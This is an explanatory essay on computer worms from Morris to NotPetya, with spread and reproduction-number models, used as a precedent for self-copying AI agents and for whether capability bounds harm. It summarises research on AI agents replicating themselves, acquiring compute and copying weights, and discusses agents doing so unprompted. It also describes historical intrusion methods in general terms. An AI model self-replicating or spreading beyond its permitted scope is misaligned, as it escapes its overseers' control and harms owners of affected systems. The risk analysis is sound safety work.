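# Computer worms from Morris to NotPetya as a precedent for self-copying AI agents

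## Worms, self-copying agents and the question of bounded harm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without the attacker breaking into each one separately. The Morris worm of November 1988 reached thousands of machines when the whole internet had about 60,000 (Spafford, *The Internet Worm Incident*, 1991). Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the 2017 worm NotPetya cost businesses worldwide roughly $10 billion. In the years between, email worms spread to millions of computers, and other worms spread without human help. Many were crude, and some did far more harm than their creators intended.

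Since 2023 researchers have asked whether AI systems could spread as worms do. Worms are the obvious precedent because they have already copied themselves across the world's computers outside anyone's control. Their history also bears on a wider dispute in AI safety about whether a failing AI system's capability limits the harm it can do.

### The vocabulary of worms

The word "worm" comes from "tapeworm", John Brunner's name for self-spreading programs in a 1975 novel. The first real programs called worms, at the research centre Xerox PARC, did useful work across a network and did not break into any computers. Spafford distinguishes a worm, which runs independently and sends out complete working copies of itself, from a virus, which attaches itself to another program and stays idle until someone starts that program, such as an infected game borrowed from a friend.

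The CS 161 textbook's *Malware* chapter instead defines a virus as malicious code that needs some user action to spread. The two definitions conflict over ILOVEYOU, a program from 2000 that needed recipients to open an email attachment. For Halstead and Righetti, it is a worm because its author did not have to compromise each machine separately.

A door lock can illustrate the other terms. If one make of lock springs open when someone pushes a bent paperclip into it, the weakness in the lock is like a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The paperclip is like an *exploit*, code that uses a vulnerability to gain control of a machine. A *patch*, a software update that removes the vulnerability, is like a replacement part that the manufacturer posts to its customers, which protects only those who fit it. What the burglar does indoors is like the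 *payload*, the part of a worm that does something to the machine beyond spreading, such as encrypting its files. Some worms had no payload.

A single exploit can work on millions of systems if they share the same flaw. Halstead and Righetti use the term *elite exploit* for one that needs no action by the victim, runs code remotely with high privileges and works on more than 10 million systems.

### Models, agents and copies

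A trained AI model consists of *weights*, which are numbers set during training and stored in a file. If the model is *open-weight*, anyone can download that file. To produce any output, such as a chatbot's reply, a computer must load the weights and run the model. Running the model is called *inference*.

A language model by itself only generates text. It becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to software, called a harness or scaffolding, that turns the text into actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as a loop. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes its next action, and the harness carries it out on a computer and sends back the result along with the history so far. This repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck.

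A *self-copying agent* can set up a working copy of itself on another machine, whether told to or on its own initiative. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), it must transfer its weights, its harness and the prompt that contains its instructions. The destination must also be powerful enough for inference. A worm has less to transfer, and the first stage of the Morris worm, which fetched the rest, was 99 lines of code.

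Kinniment and colleagues at METR, an evaluation organisation, called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". They defined it as an agent's ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install its own weights on new systems and change strategy when a plan fails. The four agents they tested fell far short, but the researchers warned that once a system had this ability, bounding what it could do "may become significantly more difficult", because any estimate would have to account for years of running time and perhaps millions of copies.

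### Who releases what

Discussions of "AI worms" often run together three different events.

A person may release a self-copying agent on purpose. The operator then supplies the goal, and the agent needs only the ability to pursue it. Air and colleagues think that both state-aligned groups and criminals have reasons to try this. They also think that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to do it, because the models and harnesses that completed the paper's tests are publicly available.

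An agent may also copy itself on its own initiative, which requires both the ability to do so and some tendency to try. Air and colleagues call these capability and propensity. Their experiment measured only capability, because they instructed the agents to copy themselves. An agent that runs on a developer's private model would also have to obtain or recreate its own weights before it could copy itself.

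A person may also use AI to write an ordinary worm. The finished program contains no model and follows a fixed routine, like any worm of twenty years ago. Halstead and Righetti analyse this case, and they worry that AI could enable moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits, which few people can do now. Watkins, a specialist interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, likewise considers attackers who use AI to speed up familiar methods a more realistic near-term concern than a leading model "roaming the internet like a digital organism".

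Past worms most resemble the deliberate release of an AI agent, since people wrote them and, in most cases, released them on purpose. They provide no evidence on whether an agent would copy itself unprompted, but they do show how a release can go wrong, because worms often had effects their creators did not intend. Robert Morris did not mean to cause damage, as Edwards noted in *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next...* (2026). Halstead and Righetti think a substantial part of NotPetya's cost may also have been accidental.

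### The bounded-harm claim

The claim tested here is that an AI system's capability limits the harm its failure can cause. If so, weak systems have small accidents, and developers can safely learn from those accidents before they build anything stronger. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) includes an early, related prediction that AI failures will grow in frequency and severity "proportionate to AIs' capability".

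OpenAI bases its release policy on a similar idea. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for a gradual transition, in which people could work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". *How we think about safety and alignment* described learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, staff observed failures that their existing tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. The episode shows that the policy can work, but one contained failure is weak evidence that failures of such systems must stay small.

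The claim that an AI system's capability limits the harm it can do matters because some people worry that humanity must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try" and cannot learn from failures. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this worry in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), and ties the phrase to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. If the claim is true, humanity can survive every failure before that point and learn from it. Otherwise, a system that nobody had thought dangerous could cause a catastrophe earlier.

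If "what a system is capable of" means everything that could follow from running it, then by definition no failure can exceed it, but nobody can know the limit in advance. The claim that capability limits harm is useful to a developer only if capability can be measured beforehand, for example by the tasks that one copy of the system completes in a test. Worms challenge this practical version of the claim.

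In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers consider it relatively implausible that an AI system's mistake could by itself lead to severe harm. They use "mistake" to mean a harmful output whose consequences the system did not foresee and the developer did not intend. They add that the potential harm grows as systems become more agentic, and they allow for exceptions, such as a system that develops a dangerous technology without recognising the danger.

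### The worm objection

The objection starts from how simple worms were. A worm could not plan or hold a conversation. It repeatedly found another machine, broke in and copied itself. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2018 analysis in which Calleja and colleagues estimate that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks of labour and Sasser, a 2004 worm, took two person-months.

ILOVEYOU still caused worldwide harm, infecting about 50 million machines and corrupting documents on them. Inspecting a single copy would not have suggested that it would spread so far.

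The size of the harm must therefore depend on something other than the program's own ability, which according to the objection is its reach and the weaknesses that computers share. The later decline of worms supports this. According to Halstead and Righetti, low-skilled authors launched major worms regularly until about 2005 and then almost stopped. There is no reason to think these worm authors had become less able, but computers had changed. Email filters were catching most junk mail, and a new default setting for updates in 2004 raised the share of up-to-date Windows XP users from 5% to 90%. A program that could have spread worldwide in 2001 would have had far fewer ways to get into computers a decade later.

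If the premises hold, the capability of one copy does not limit the harm. The conclusion extends to AI only if self-copying agents would find weaknesses to spread through, as worms did. Kinniment and colleagues give some reason to expect this, arguing that even "low-tech" threats such as ransomware or blackmail could do significant harm if a large population of copies carried them out. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, complains that people who fear AI replication rarely study similar autonomous systems and what constrained them. Studying those systems could weaken the objection as easily as support it, because most worms ran into limits of their own.

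### Reach, damage and knock-on losses

A simple sum separates the quantities in the argument:

**harm = machines reached × damage per machine + knock-on losses**

Knock-on losses fall on people whose machines the worm never touched, such as the customers of an infected shipping company. A program's capability affects how much damage it does to each machine and partly determines how many machines it reaches. But reach also depends on how many machines share a weakness, and knock-on losses depend on who relies on those machines. A test of one copy on one target measures neither of these factors. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) offers a scheme for rating AI risks that includes such factors as how tightly an AI system connects to other components and the most damage that malicious use of the systems under its control could do.

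Halstead and Righetti estimate that, in 2017, WannaCry infected some 230,000 machines and cost about $1 billion, while NotPetya infected some 670,000 and cost about $10 billion. That is roughly $4,300 and $15,000 per machine, including knock-on losses. NotPetya cost ten times as much because it infected about three times as many machines and the loss per machine was a little over three times as high. SQL Slammer, in 2003, by contrast, had no payload, so it did little direct damage to each machine. It caused harm by clogging networks with traffic.

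All counts of infected machines are rough, and a question mark in the table below marks the roughest. The figure for the Morris worm combines Spafford's 60,000 computers with the "roughly 10 percent" that Edwards repeats; Spafford himself wrote only of "thousands". The other rows follow Halstead and Righetti, who used a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Cost estimates for the early worms are much less reliable than the counts. The dataset puts the cost of SoBig (2003) at $65 billion and MyDoom (2004) at $67 billion, and Halstead and Righetti consider both substantial overestimates.

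| Worm | Year | Way in | Machines infected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | Software flaws, guessed passwords, trusted logins | about 6,000 (?) | Overloaded machines |
| Melissa | 1999 | Email | about 100,000 | Heavy network traffic |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Email | about 50 million | Corrupted documents |
| Code Red | 2001 | Software flaw, no user action | about 360,000 | Defaced websites, attacks on chosen sites |
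| Nimda | 2001 | Software flaws and email | over 1.3 million | Heavy network traffic |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | Software flaw, no user action | over 75,000 | Heavy network traffic |
| Sasser | 2004 | Software flaw, no user action | 500,000 to 1 million | Heavy network traffic |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | Email and deception | 1 to 50 million (?) | Network of hijacked machines, attacks on anti-spam sites |
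| Conficker | 2008 | Software flaw, no user action | about 10 million | Network of hijacked machines, never used in a major attack |
| WannaCry | 2017 | Leaked exploit, no user action | about 230,000 | Encrypted files for ransom |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Leaked exploits, no user action | about 670,000 | Encrypted files |

### Borrowed capability and limited damage

A defender of the bounded-harm claim can reply that worms relied on the work of skilled people. WannaCry, in May 2017, and NotPetya, in late June, both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. On this view, the programs look simple only because experts had already done the hard part, and a fair measure of capability would include that work. The reply fits the early email worms less well, since they relied on people opening attachments and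 needed no sophisticated exploit.

Its bearing on AI is also debatable, because an agent of modest ability could borrow exploits too. One participant in *Adaptive agentic worms are here*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, claims that a worm with a library of known exploits could bring down about half of US organisations, but gives no evidence for the figure.

Another reply is that, although worms spread out of proportion to their ability, the damage stayed limited and repairable. Programmers at Berkeley and Purdue had published patches and a simple way to stop the Morris worm by the evening after its release in 1988. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, a tenth of the $100 billion threshold that OpenAI uses to decide which AI capabilities to track. That threshold, along with mass deaths, is a reasonable mark for catastrophic scale. This reply would support a looser version of the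 bounded-harm claim, that a weak system may do surprising harm but people recover and learn from it. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion similarly expects small self-copying models to be a major hassle for their victims, with financial losses perhaps not much greater than those from conventional attacks.

Halstead and Righetti are less reassured by the record. WannaCry was halted after seven hours by an accidental kill switch, a condition in the code that makes a worm stop. NotPetya's developers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that, with modest changes to the code, worst-case versions of either attack could plausibly have cost on the order of $100 billion.

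## The Morris worm of 1988

Robert Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University when he wrote the worm. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how poor security on computer networks was. He designed the program to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. But it disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States within a night.

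### The outbreak

The worm began to spread shortly after 5 pm Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November. Mail logs show it at Cornell at 5:02, although according to the Second Circuit, Morris released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide where it came from. The worm had reached Stanford by 9 pm, Berkeley and Princeton soon after 10, and Dartmouth and the University of Utah before midnight, according to Spafford's chronology.

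Administrators noticed the worm because their computers slowed down. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* records what happened to the main computer of Utah's computer science department. Its load, the average number of jobs ready to run, was between 0.5 and 2 on a normal evening. The load reached 5 about half an hour after infection and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 running processes and became unusable. A member of staff killed off the copies, but within about 20 minutes new ones had pushed the load to 27. He then shut the machine down. Half an hour later it was running again, and the load was 37 even though he was killing copies continuously.

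Morris soon realised that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected and contacted a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 am the friend anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, but the message sat for about 20 hours at a mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis. Many sites had also shut off their mail because the worm was arriving that way. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the program apart, calls shutting off mail a serious mistake. The worm had other ways in, so a site without mail was still exposed and could no longer receive the fix.

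Programmers at Berkeley posted a first patch just before 6 am on Thursday, but it blocked only one of the worm's routes into a machine. At about 8 am another Berkeley programmer worked out the route it had missed and emailed his colleagues, who did not read the message for 12 hours. On Thursday afternoon staff at Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected patched machines. By Friday morning teams at MIT and Berkeley had translated the whole program back into readable code. Most machines were back on the network by Tuesday 8 November, though stray copies kept trying to infect others until early December.

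### How the program spread

Each copy first looked for other computers to attack. Seeley found that it tried gateways first, the machines that joined one network to another. It then tried machines named in the local computer's files, because these were likely to accept a login without a password. It tried random addresses only when it had used these up.

The Morris worm had four ways to break into a computer. One was a flaw in *finger*, a service that gave out information about a computer's users, such as their full names. The service set aside a fixed amount of memory for each query and did not check whether the query fitted. The worm sent a query that was slightly too long. The excess overwrote the part of memory that controlled what the computer would do next, so the computer ran instructions hidden in the query. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

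The worm also got in through *sendmail*, the program that delivered electronic mail. A testing feature in the program let a sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and many suppliers and administrators left it switched on. The worm used trusted logins as well, which let a user of one machine work on another without typing a password.

Finally, it guessed passwords. Each computer kept its users' passwords in scrambled form in a file that anyone could read, so the worm could scramble a guess the same way and check for a match. It tried variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the computer's own dictionary. Some sites told Spafford that this broke more than half of their passwords.

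Once the worm could run commands on a new machine, it sent over the 99-line first-stage program as source code, the text a programmer writes. The new machine's own software turned this into a working program. The first stage then connected back to the computer that had sent it, identified itself with an agreed number and fetched the main program.

The main program came already compiled in two versions, one for VAX computers and one for Sun 3 workstations, both running Berkeley's variety of the Unix operating system. The worm tried each version in turn. Neither would run on any other computer, so the infection failed there. The finger attack worked only on VAX machines, although Spafford notes that a version for the Sun would have taken hours to write.

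Morris needed considerable skill to combine the four routes, but he did not have to discover all of them, because some of the weaknesses were already known. Eichin and Rochlis report that several people had told Berkeley about the sendmail feature years before. In May 1988 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz had apparently broken in through a similar flaw in another finger program, and an administrator there warned Berkeley that its version had the same problem. Seeley reports that nobody appreciated how serious the flaw was.

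### The reinfection fault

Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so a new copy checked whether another was already running. If so, one of the two, chosen at random, was supposed to quit.

Morris also foresaw that an administrator could run a harmless decoy that answered as if it were a copy of the worm, and that every real copy might then give way to it. According to the Second Circuit, he got round this by making the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. In the finished program, about one copy in seven, which Spafford calls "immortal", skipped the check and never took part in a coin toss again.

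A small example shows how they build up. Suppose that 28 new copies reach a machine every hour. This is close to the rate at which one computer at the University of Chicago logged attacks that night, more than 225 in seven and a half hours. One in seven skips the check, which adds 4 permanent copies an hour. The other 24 each meet the ordinary copy already there, and one of the two loses. But Seeley worked out that a loser kept running for at least 15 minutes before it quit, so about 6 losers (24 × ¼) are active at any moment. With the one surviving ordinary copy, the total is:

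**copies after *t* hours = 1 + 6 + 4*t***

If every copy had to run the check, all 28 arrivals would toss the coin. At any moment there would be 7 losers and one survivor, so the total would stay at 8.

| Hours of reinfection | Copies, if one in seven skips the check | Copies, if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 19 | 8 |
| 6 | 31 | 8 |
| 12 | 55 | 8 |

The same rule would have done little harm if reinfection had been rare. With one new copy a day, a machine would gain one permanent copy a week. Switching a computer off killed the worm, and the Second Circuit notes that people typically did this every week or two. Morris underestimated how often copies would reach machines that already had one.

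Utah's computer filled up faster than the one in the example, partly because the worm had other faults. A new copy did not inherit its parent's list of infected machines, so it was liable to attack the parent's machine again. Eichin and Rochlis also found timing errors. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, only one could answer later arrivals, and the rest became permanent as well. On a slow machine the check could time out, which also made copies permanent. Overload therefore produced more permanent copies, which added to the overload. Each extra copy also attacked other machines, raising the rate of reinfection across the network, which the example holds fixed.

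Spafford considers the one-in-seven rule the likely main cause of the overload, while Seeley treats it as one of several causes. In the example, the population reaches a steady size if copies are just slow to quit, and keeps climbing only if some never quit. That supports Spafford's emphasis on permanent copies, though the timing errors created them too. Seeley is unsure whether the weak population control was a mistake or a deliberate compromise between spreading fast and staying hidden.

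This fault is directly relevant to the claim that a system's measured capability limits the harm it can do. One copy on one machine was a minor nuisance. Morris had tried out parts of the program beforehand, and Cornell's mail logs show tests of the sendmail attack from 19 October. He could learn from such tests whether a break-in worked, but not how often thousands of copies would reinfect one another's machines, because that depended on the network as a whole.

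### Damage without a payload

The worm had no destructive payload. It did not delete or alter users' files, and it did not send the passwords it guessed back to its author. Almost all the damage Seeley lists was a side effect of the copying or of people's attempts to stop it. Copies crowded out ordinary work and crashed some machines. Restarting computers to clear out the copies destroyed long-running jobs. Administrators shut gateways between major research networks, which delayed mail by up to several days and caused some projects to miss deadlines. Managers at one institution were so frightened that they wiped every disk that had been online.

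The overload also ended the outbreak. Eichin and Rochlis argue that reinfection was critical to the worm's "ultimate 'failure'", because it drew attention to a program that had been built to hide. A version with a working check for existing infections would have done less damage that night, but it might have stayed on thousands of machines for much longer. Experts consulted for *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said that a slightly enhanced program could have erased files, or gone undetected for weeks while it changed them. The harm stayed repairable partly because Morris had not written the worm to erase or change files.

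### How many machines, and at what cost

Neither figure in the best-known claim about the worm, that it infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, comes from a count. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) gives the percentage, and Toohey's *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988* (2025) gives both.

*With Microscope and Tweezers* explains where the figure of 6,000 infected machines came from. On the evening of 3 November, a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT officials, who said that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The estimate was "a pure guess", but reporters applied it to the whole internet and arrived at 6,000. Some explained the calculation, but many reported only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

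Sites differed greatly in how many VAX and Sun machines they had and how well they had secured them, so MIT was not a reliable sample. At the research institute SRI, the worm infected between a third and a half of the about 120 machines in one centre. At the University of Pennsylvania, it made 210 infection attempts in 12 hours, but according to Spafford, none of the machines it attacked was susceptible.

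Later estimates are mostly lower. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network told GAO that between 1,000 and 3,000 machines were infected. Spafford first wrote that the worm had affected less than 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000, and later gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. The bottom of the Harvard range looks too low, since a Stanford user reported that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on that campus. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than a few thousand machines.

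The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. GAO reports that NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its losses at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated its own at $100,000, mostly in staff time. If both estimates are right, the researcher's lower figure is too low. The Second Circuit cites costs of $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Even a total of $10 million across 6,000 machines would be about $1,700 per machine, before adjusting for inflation, compared with roughly $15,000 for NotPetya.

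People also disagree about how long the disruption lasted. Metzger (1998), in a mailing-list post for the tenth anniversary, rejected the idea that the internet had been useless for days. Metzger's employer, the research company Bellcore, shut down most of its network in the morning and had most of it back the same evening. But Spafford knew of other sites that were still disconnected three weeks later. The length of the disruption therefore depended partly on how cautiously each site responded.

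### The trial, CERT and Spafford's verdict

A jury convicted Morris in January 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government should have had to prove that he meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the law at the time required proof only that he intended to access the computers without authorisation. A person who released a worm could therefore be guilty of a serious crime even if a programming mistake caused all the damage.

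About 50 people met at the National Computer Security Center on 8 November to review the response to the worm. They concluded that an informal circle of volunteer Unix experts who knew one another had stopped it. They recommended a permanent crisis centre, but the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency founded one only after a separate break-in on a military network later that month. This was the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, now the CERT Coordination Center. Its job was to connect the people responding to emergencies.

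According to GAO, several suppliers had reportedly still not sent customers patches for the sendmail and finger flaws more than a month after the worm. One large supplier said it sold several kinds of computer, each with several versions of Unix, so a single fix required about 12 patches. Some customers did not install the patches they received.

Fifteen years later, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford judged that the profession had either missed the lessons of 1988 or failed to value them. Buffer overflows still accounted for more than a quarter of newly reported flaws, and suppliers still shipped software with unnecessary services switched on. In his view, CERT often published its warnings weeks or months after the mailing lists had. He also thought the network had become easier to infect. The variety of operating systems in 1988 had limited the worm to at most a tenth of the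 internet, but by 2003 far more computers ran the same software, and most of their users had little training in running them.

Spafford expected to write much the same article again in 2013 or 2018. His prediction was too pessimistic, at least about worms, which began to decline about two years after he made it.

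## How fast worms spread, and why shared software flaws matter

The Morris worm found most of its targets in lists of nearby computers that it read on the machines it had infected. Guessing addresses at random would have worked badly in 1988, because the internet's 60,000 computers used only a tiny fraction of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses. By 2001, enough addresses were in use for worms to spread by guessing alone. One short equation describes how these worms grew and separates the worm's contribution to its spread from that of the world's computers.

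### Random scanning and the logistic curve

A worm that scans at random picks one of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) IPv4 addresses, sends a probe there and picks another. Most probes reach nothing, or a computer without the flaw it exploits. But every newly infected machine sends probes too, so the worm spreads faster as it infects more machines.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, turned this process into a model. Let *N* be the number of vulnerable machines and *a* the share of them that the worm has infected so far. Let *K* be the number of machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine it finds is still clean. Later, a share *a* of the machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only *K*(1 − *a*) per hour. In a short time *dt*, the *Na* infected machines together infect

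**N da = (N a) × K (1 − a) × dt**

Dividing both sides by *N dt* gives the logistic equation, which epidemiologists also use for diseases:

**da/dt = K a (1 − a)**

In words, the speed of growth is the early rate times the infected share times the share still clean. Growth is slow at first because few machines are attacking, fastest when half are infected, and slow again when few targets remain. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

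**a(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))**

Here *T* is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Long before *T*, the infected share grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2/*K* (about 0.69/*K*) hours, and it approaches 100% long after *T*.

The model assumes that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak, that all infected machines attack equally fast, and that each can reach every other machine. It also describes an average outbreak, though chance events early on affect how fast a worm spreads. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated the same worm 100 times. After four hours it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but about 80% in the faster runs.

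*Internet Quarantine* also gives a formula for *K*. If each copy sends *r* probes per second, and each probe has a chance of *N*/2³² of hitting a vulnerable machine, then

**K = r × N / 2³²** (per second)

A test of one copy could measure *r* but not *N*, which the worm's author does not control and may not know.

### Slammer: half the victims in about two minutes

Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a buffer overflow in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, for which a patch had been available for six months. The worm and its addressing information fitted into one 404-byte packet, about the length of a short paragraph. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected machines but thought the true number was higher.

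Their preliminary report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), put the early doubling time at 8.5 seconds. That is enough to work out what the logistic curve predicts from a single infected machine:

- *K* = 0.69/8.5, or about 0.082 per second.
- The worm reaches half of the 75,000 machines after ln(75,000)/*K* = 11.2/0.082, or about 137 seconds. That is roughly 2.3 minutes.
- It reaches 90% after a further ln(9)/*K*, or 27 seconds. The total is less than three minutes.

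The published doubling time of 8.5 seconds is probably too long. The report estimated that each copy infected about 7 machines a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. But newly infected machines start attacking at once, so the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2/*K*, where *K* is the infection rate per copy, or about every 6 seconds. With that figure, the worm would reach half its victims in 1.6 minutes.

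The real outbreak followed the curve closely at first and then fell behind it. After about three minutes, all copies together were sending 55 million probes a second, and the total then grew more slowly. Each copy had averaged about 4,000 probes a second early on, so 75,000 copies at that rate would have sent 300 million. The network could not carry that much traffic. Copies at the same site shared one connection, and some networks shut down under the load, so each new infection added fewer probes. Slammer still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers' monitors were not precise enough to show exactly when each machine was infected.

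The congestion that slowed the worm also caused most of the harm. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington lost its data-entry terminals, and airlines cancelled flights. Within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy because little else used the same channel. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly all the machines it would reach. *Inside the Slammer Worm* points out that a version that stopped probing after ten minutes could have stayed on many of those machines undetected.

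### Code Red: waiting for an answer

Code Red had exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software 18 months earlier. A security company published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared in mid-July and barely spread, because every copy started its random number generator from the same value. New copies therefore tried the same addresses in the same order as earlier ones.

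*Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports that on 19 July a version that started from a random value infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. It was otherwise almost identical to the first version. Like Morris's reinfection fault, the first version's fault mattered only when there were many copies, but it limited the worm's spread instead of making the worm more disruptive.

Even the corrected version of Code Red was far slower than Slammer, because it had to open a two-way connection before it could send its attack. It contacted an address, waited for an answer, and gave up after a set time if none came. Most random addresses didn't answer. Each copy ran 99 of these attempts at once, but nearly all of them were waiting at any given moment, so it managed only about 11 probes a second.

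Slammer sent its whole attack in a single packet and did not need a reply, so a faster internet connection let it spread faster. The extra speed did little for Code Red, which had to wait for a response from each machine it tried to reach.

| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 4,000 bytes | 404 bytes |
| Machines infected | about 360,000 | at least 75,000 |
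| Probes per second from each copy | about 11 | about 4,000 |
| Main limit on speed | Waiting for replies | Bandwidth |
| Early growth rate *K* | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | about 7 per minute |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Doubling time from ln 2/*K* | 23 to 26 minutes | 6 seconds |

The formula for *K* is only a rough guide to these rates. It gives 3.3 per hour for Code Red, about twice the measured rate, and 4.2 per minute for Slammer, well below the measured rate. The undercount of Slammer's victims may explain some of the gap for that worm. Bandwidth would limit a self-copying AI agent much more than it limited these worms, because the agent's weights can take up many gigabytes.

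### The reproduction number

In the logistic model, a worm with any growth rate above zero eventually infects every vulnerable machine. Real worms can die out because people clean infected machines or disconnect them. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) uses a standard epidemic model that includes this removal. In that model, a major outbreak happens only if the worm initially infects machines faster than people clean or disconnect them.

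The *reproduction number*, *R*, expresses the same condition. It is the average number of new machines that each infected machine infects before someone cleans it. Early in an outbreak it equals *K* times *D*, the average time a machine stays infected. If people have already patched a share *p* of the vulnerable machines, and firewalls block a share *f* of the probes, then

**R = K × D × (1 − p) × (1 − f)**

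Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Code Red's rate of 1.8 per hour gives the following results, with illustrative values for the defences:

| Defences | Calculation | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Owners clean machines after 24 hours | 1.8 × 24 | 43 |
| The same, with half the machines patched | 1.8 × 24 × 0.5 | 22 |
| The same, with firewalls also blocking half the probes | 1.8 × 24 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 11 |
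| The same, but owners clean machines after 2 hours | 1.8 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.9 |

If cleaning took a day, patching alone would have to cover almost 98% of machines to stop this worm. When patching, firewalls and cleaning are used together, much more ordinary levels of each are enough, because their effects multiply. Stopping Slammer by cleaning alone would have meant cleaning each machine within about 8.5 seconds. Even if owners had patched nine in ten machines and firewalls had blocked nine in ten of the remaining probes, people would have had only 14 minutes to clean each machine.

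Code Red provided a natural test of patching, because its author had programmed it to stop spreading late each month and it started again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues estimated that its growth rate had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour, and inferred that owners had fixed more than half the vulnerable machines in the meantime. The paper *Code-Red* checked a sample of the July victims directly each day and found that only about 32% had the patch before the worm returned. That alone would have lowered the rate to about 1.2. Some internet providers had also blocked web traffic to and from their customers, which may account for part of the difference.

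The patched share rose to 64% only after the second outbreak had begun. Many owners may not have realised that they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

*Internet Quarantine* tested faster, automatic defences in simulation. The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 10 probes a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, so each copy needed about 20 minutes to find a new victim. A system that cut off every infected machine within 20 minutes contained the outbreak. The real Code Red spread at roughly half that rate and would have allowed more time. A system that recognised the worm's code could take up to two hours and still contain it, because one sample was enough to block every copy. It would lose this advantage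 if each copy looked different.

These results assumed that every network filtered traffic. When only the 100 best-connected networks did, their filters covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but a worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18% of those machines within a day, however quickly the filters reacted. A firewall with a few gaps lowers the reproduction number but may not bring it below 1 against a fast enough worm.

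Automatic defences also make mistakes, so Zou and colleagues proposed isolating any machine that looked suspicious and releasing it after a short time, even if nobody had inspected it. If a detector takes ten seconds on average to notice an infected machine and then isolates it for ten seconds, about half of the infected machines are isolated at any moment, which roughly halves the worm's growth rate. That would give defenders more time against a slow worm, but halving a reproduction number of 43 would still leave it above 20.

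In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) aimed to stop a worm in its earliest stages. Their model treats each infection as a chance event, which suits those stages because so few machines are infected that the worm may still die out by chance.

### How much faster a planned worm could be

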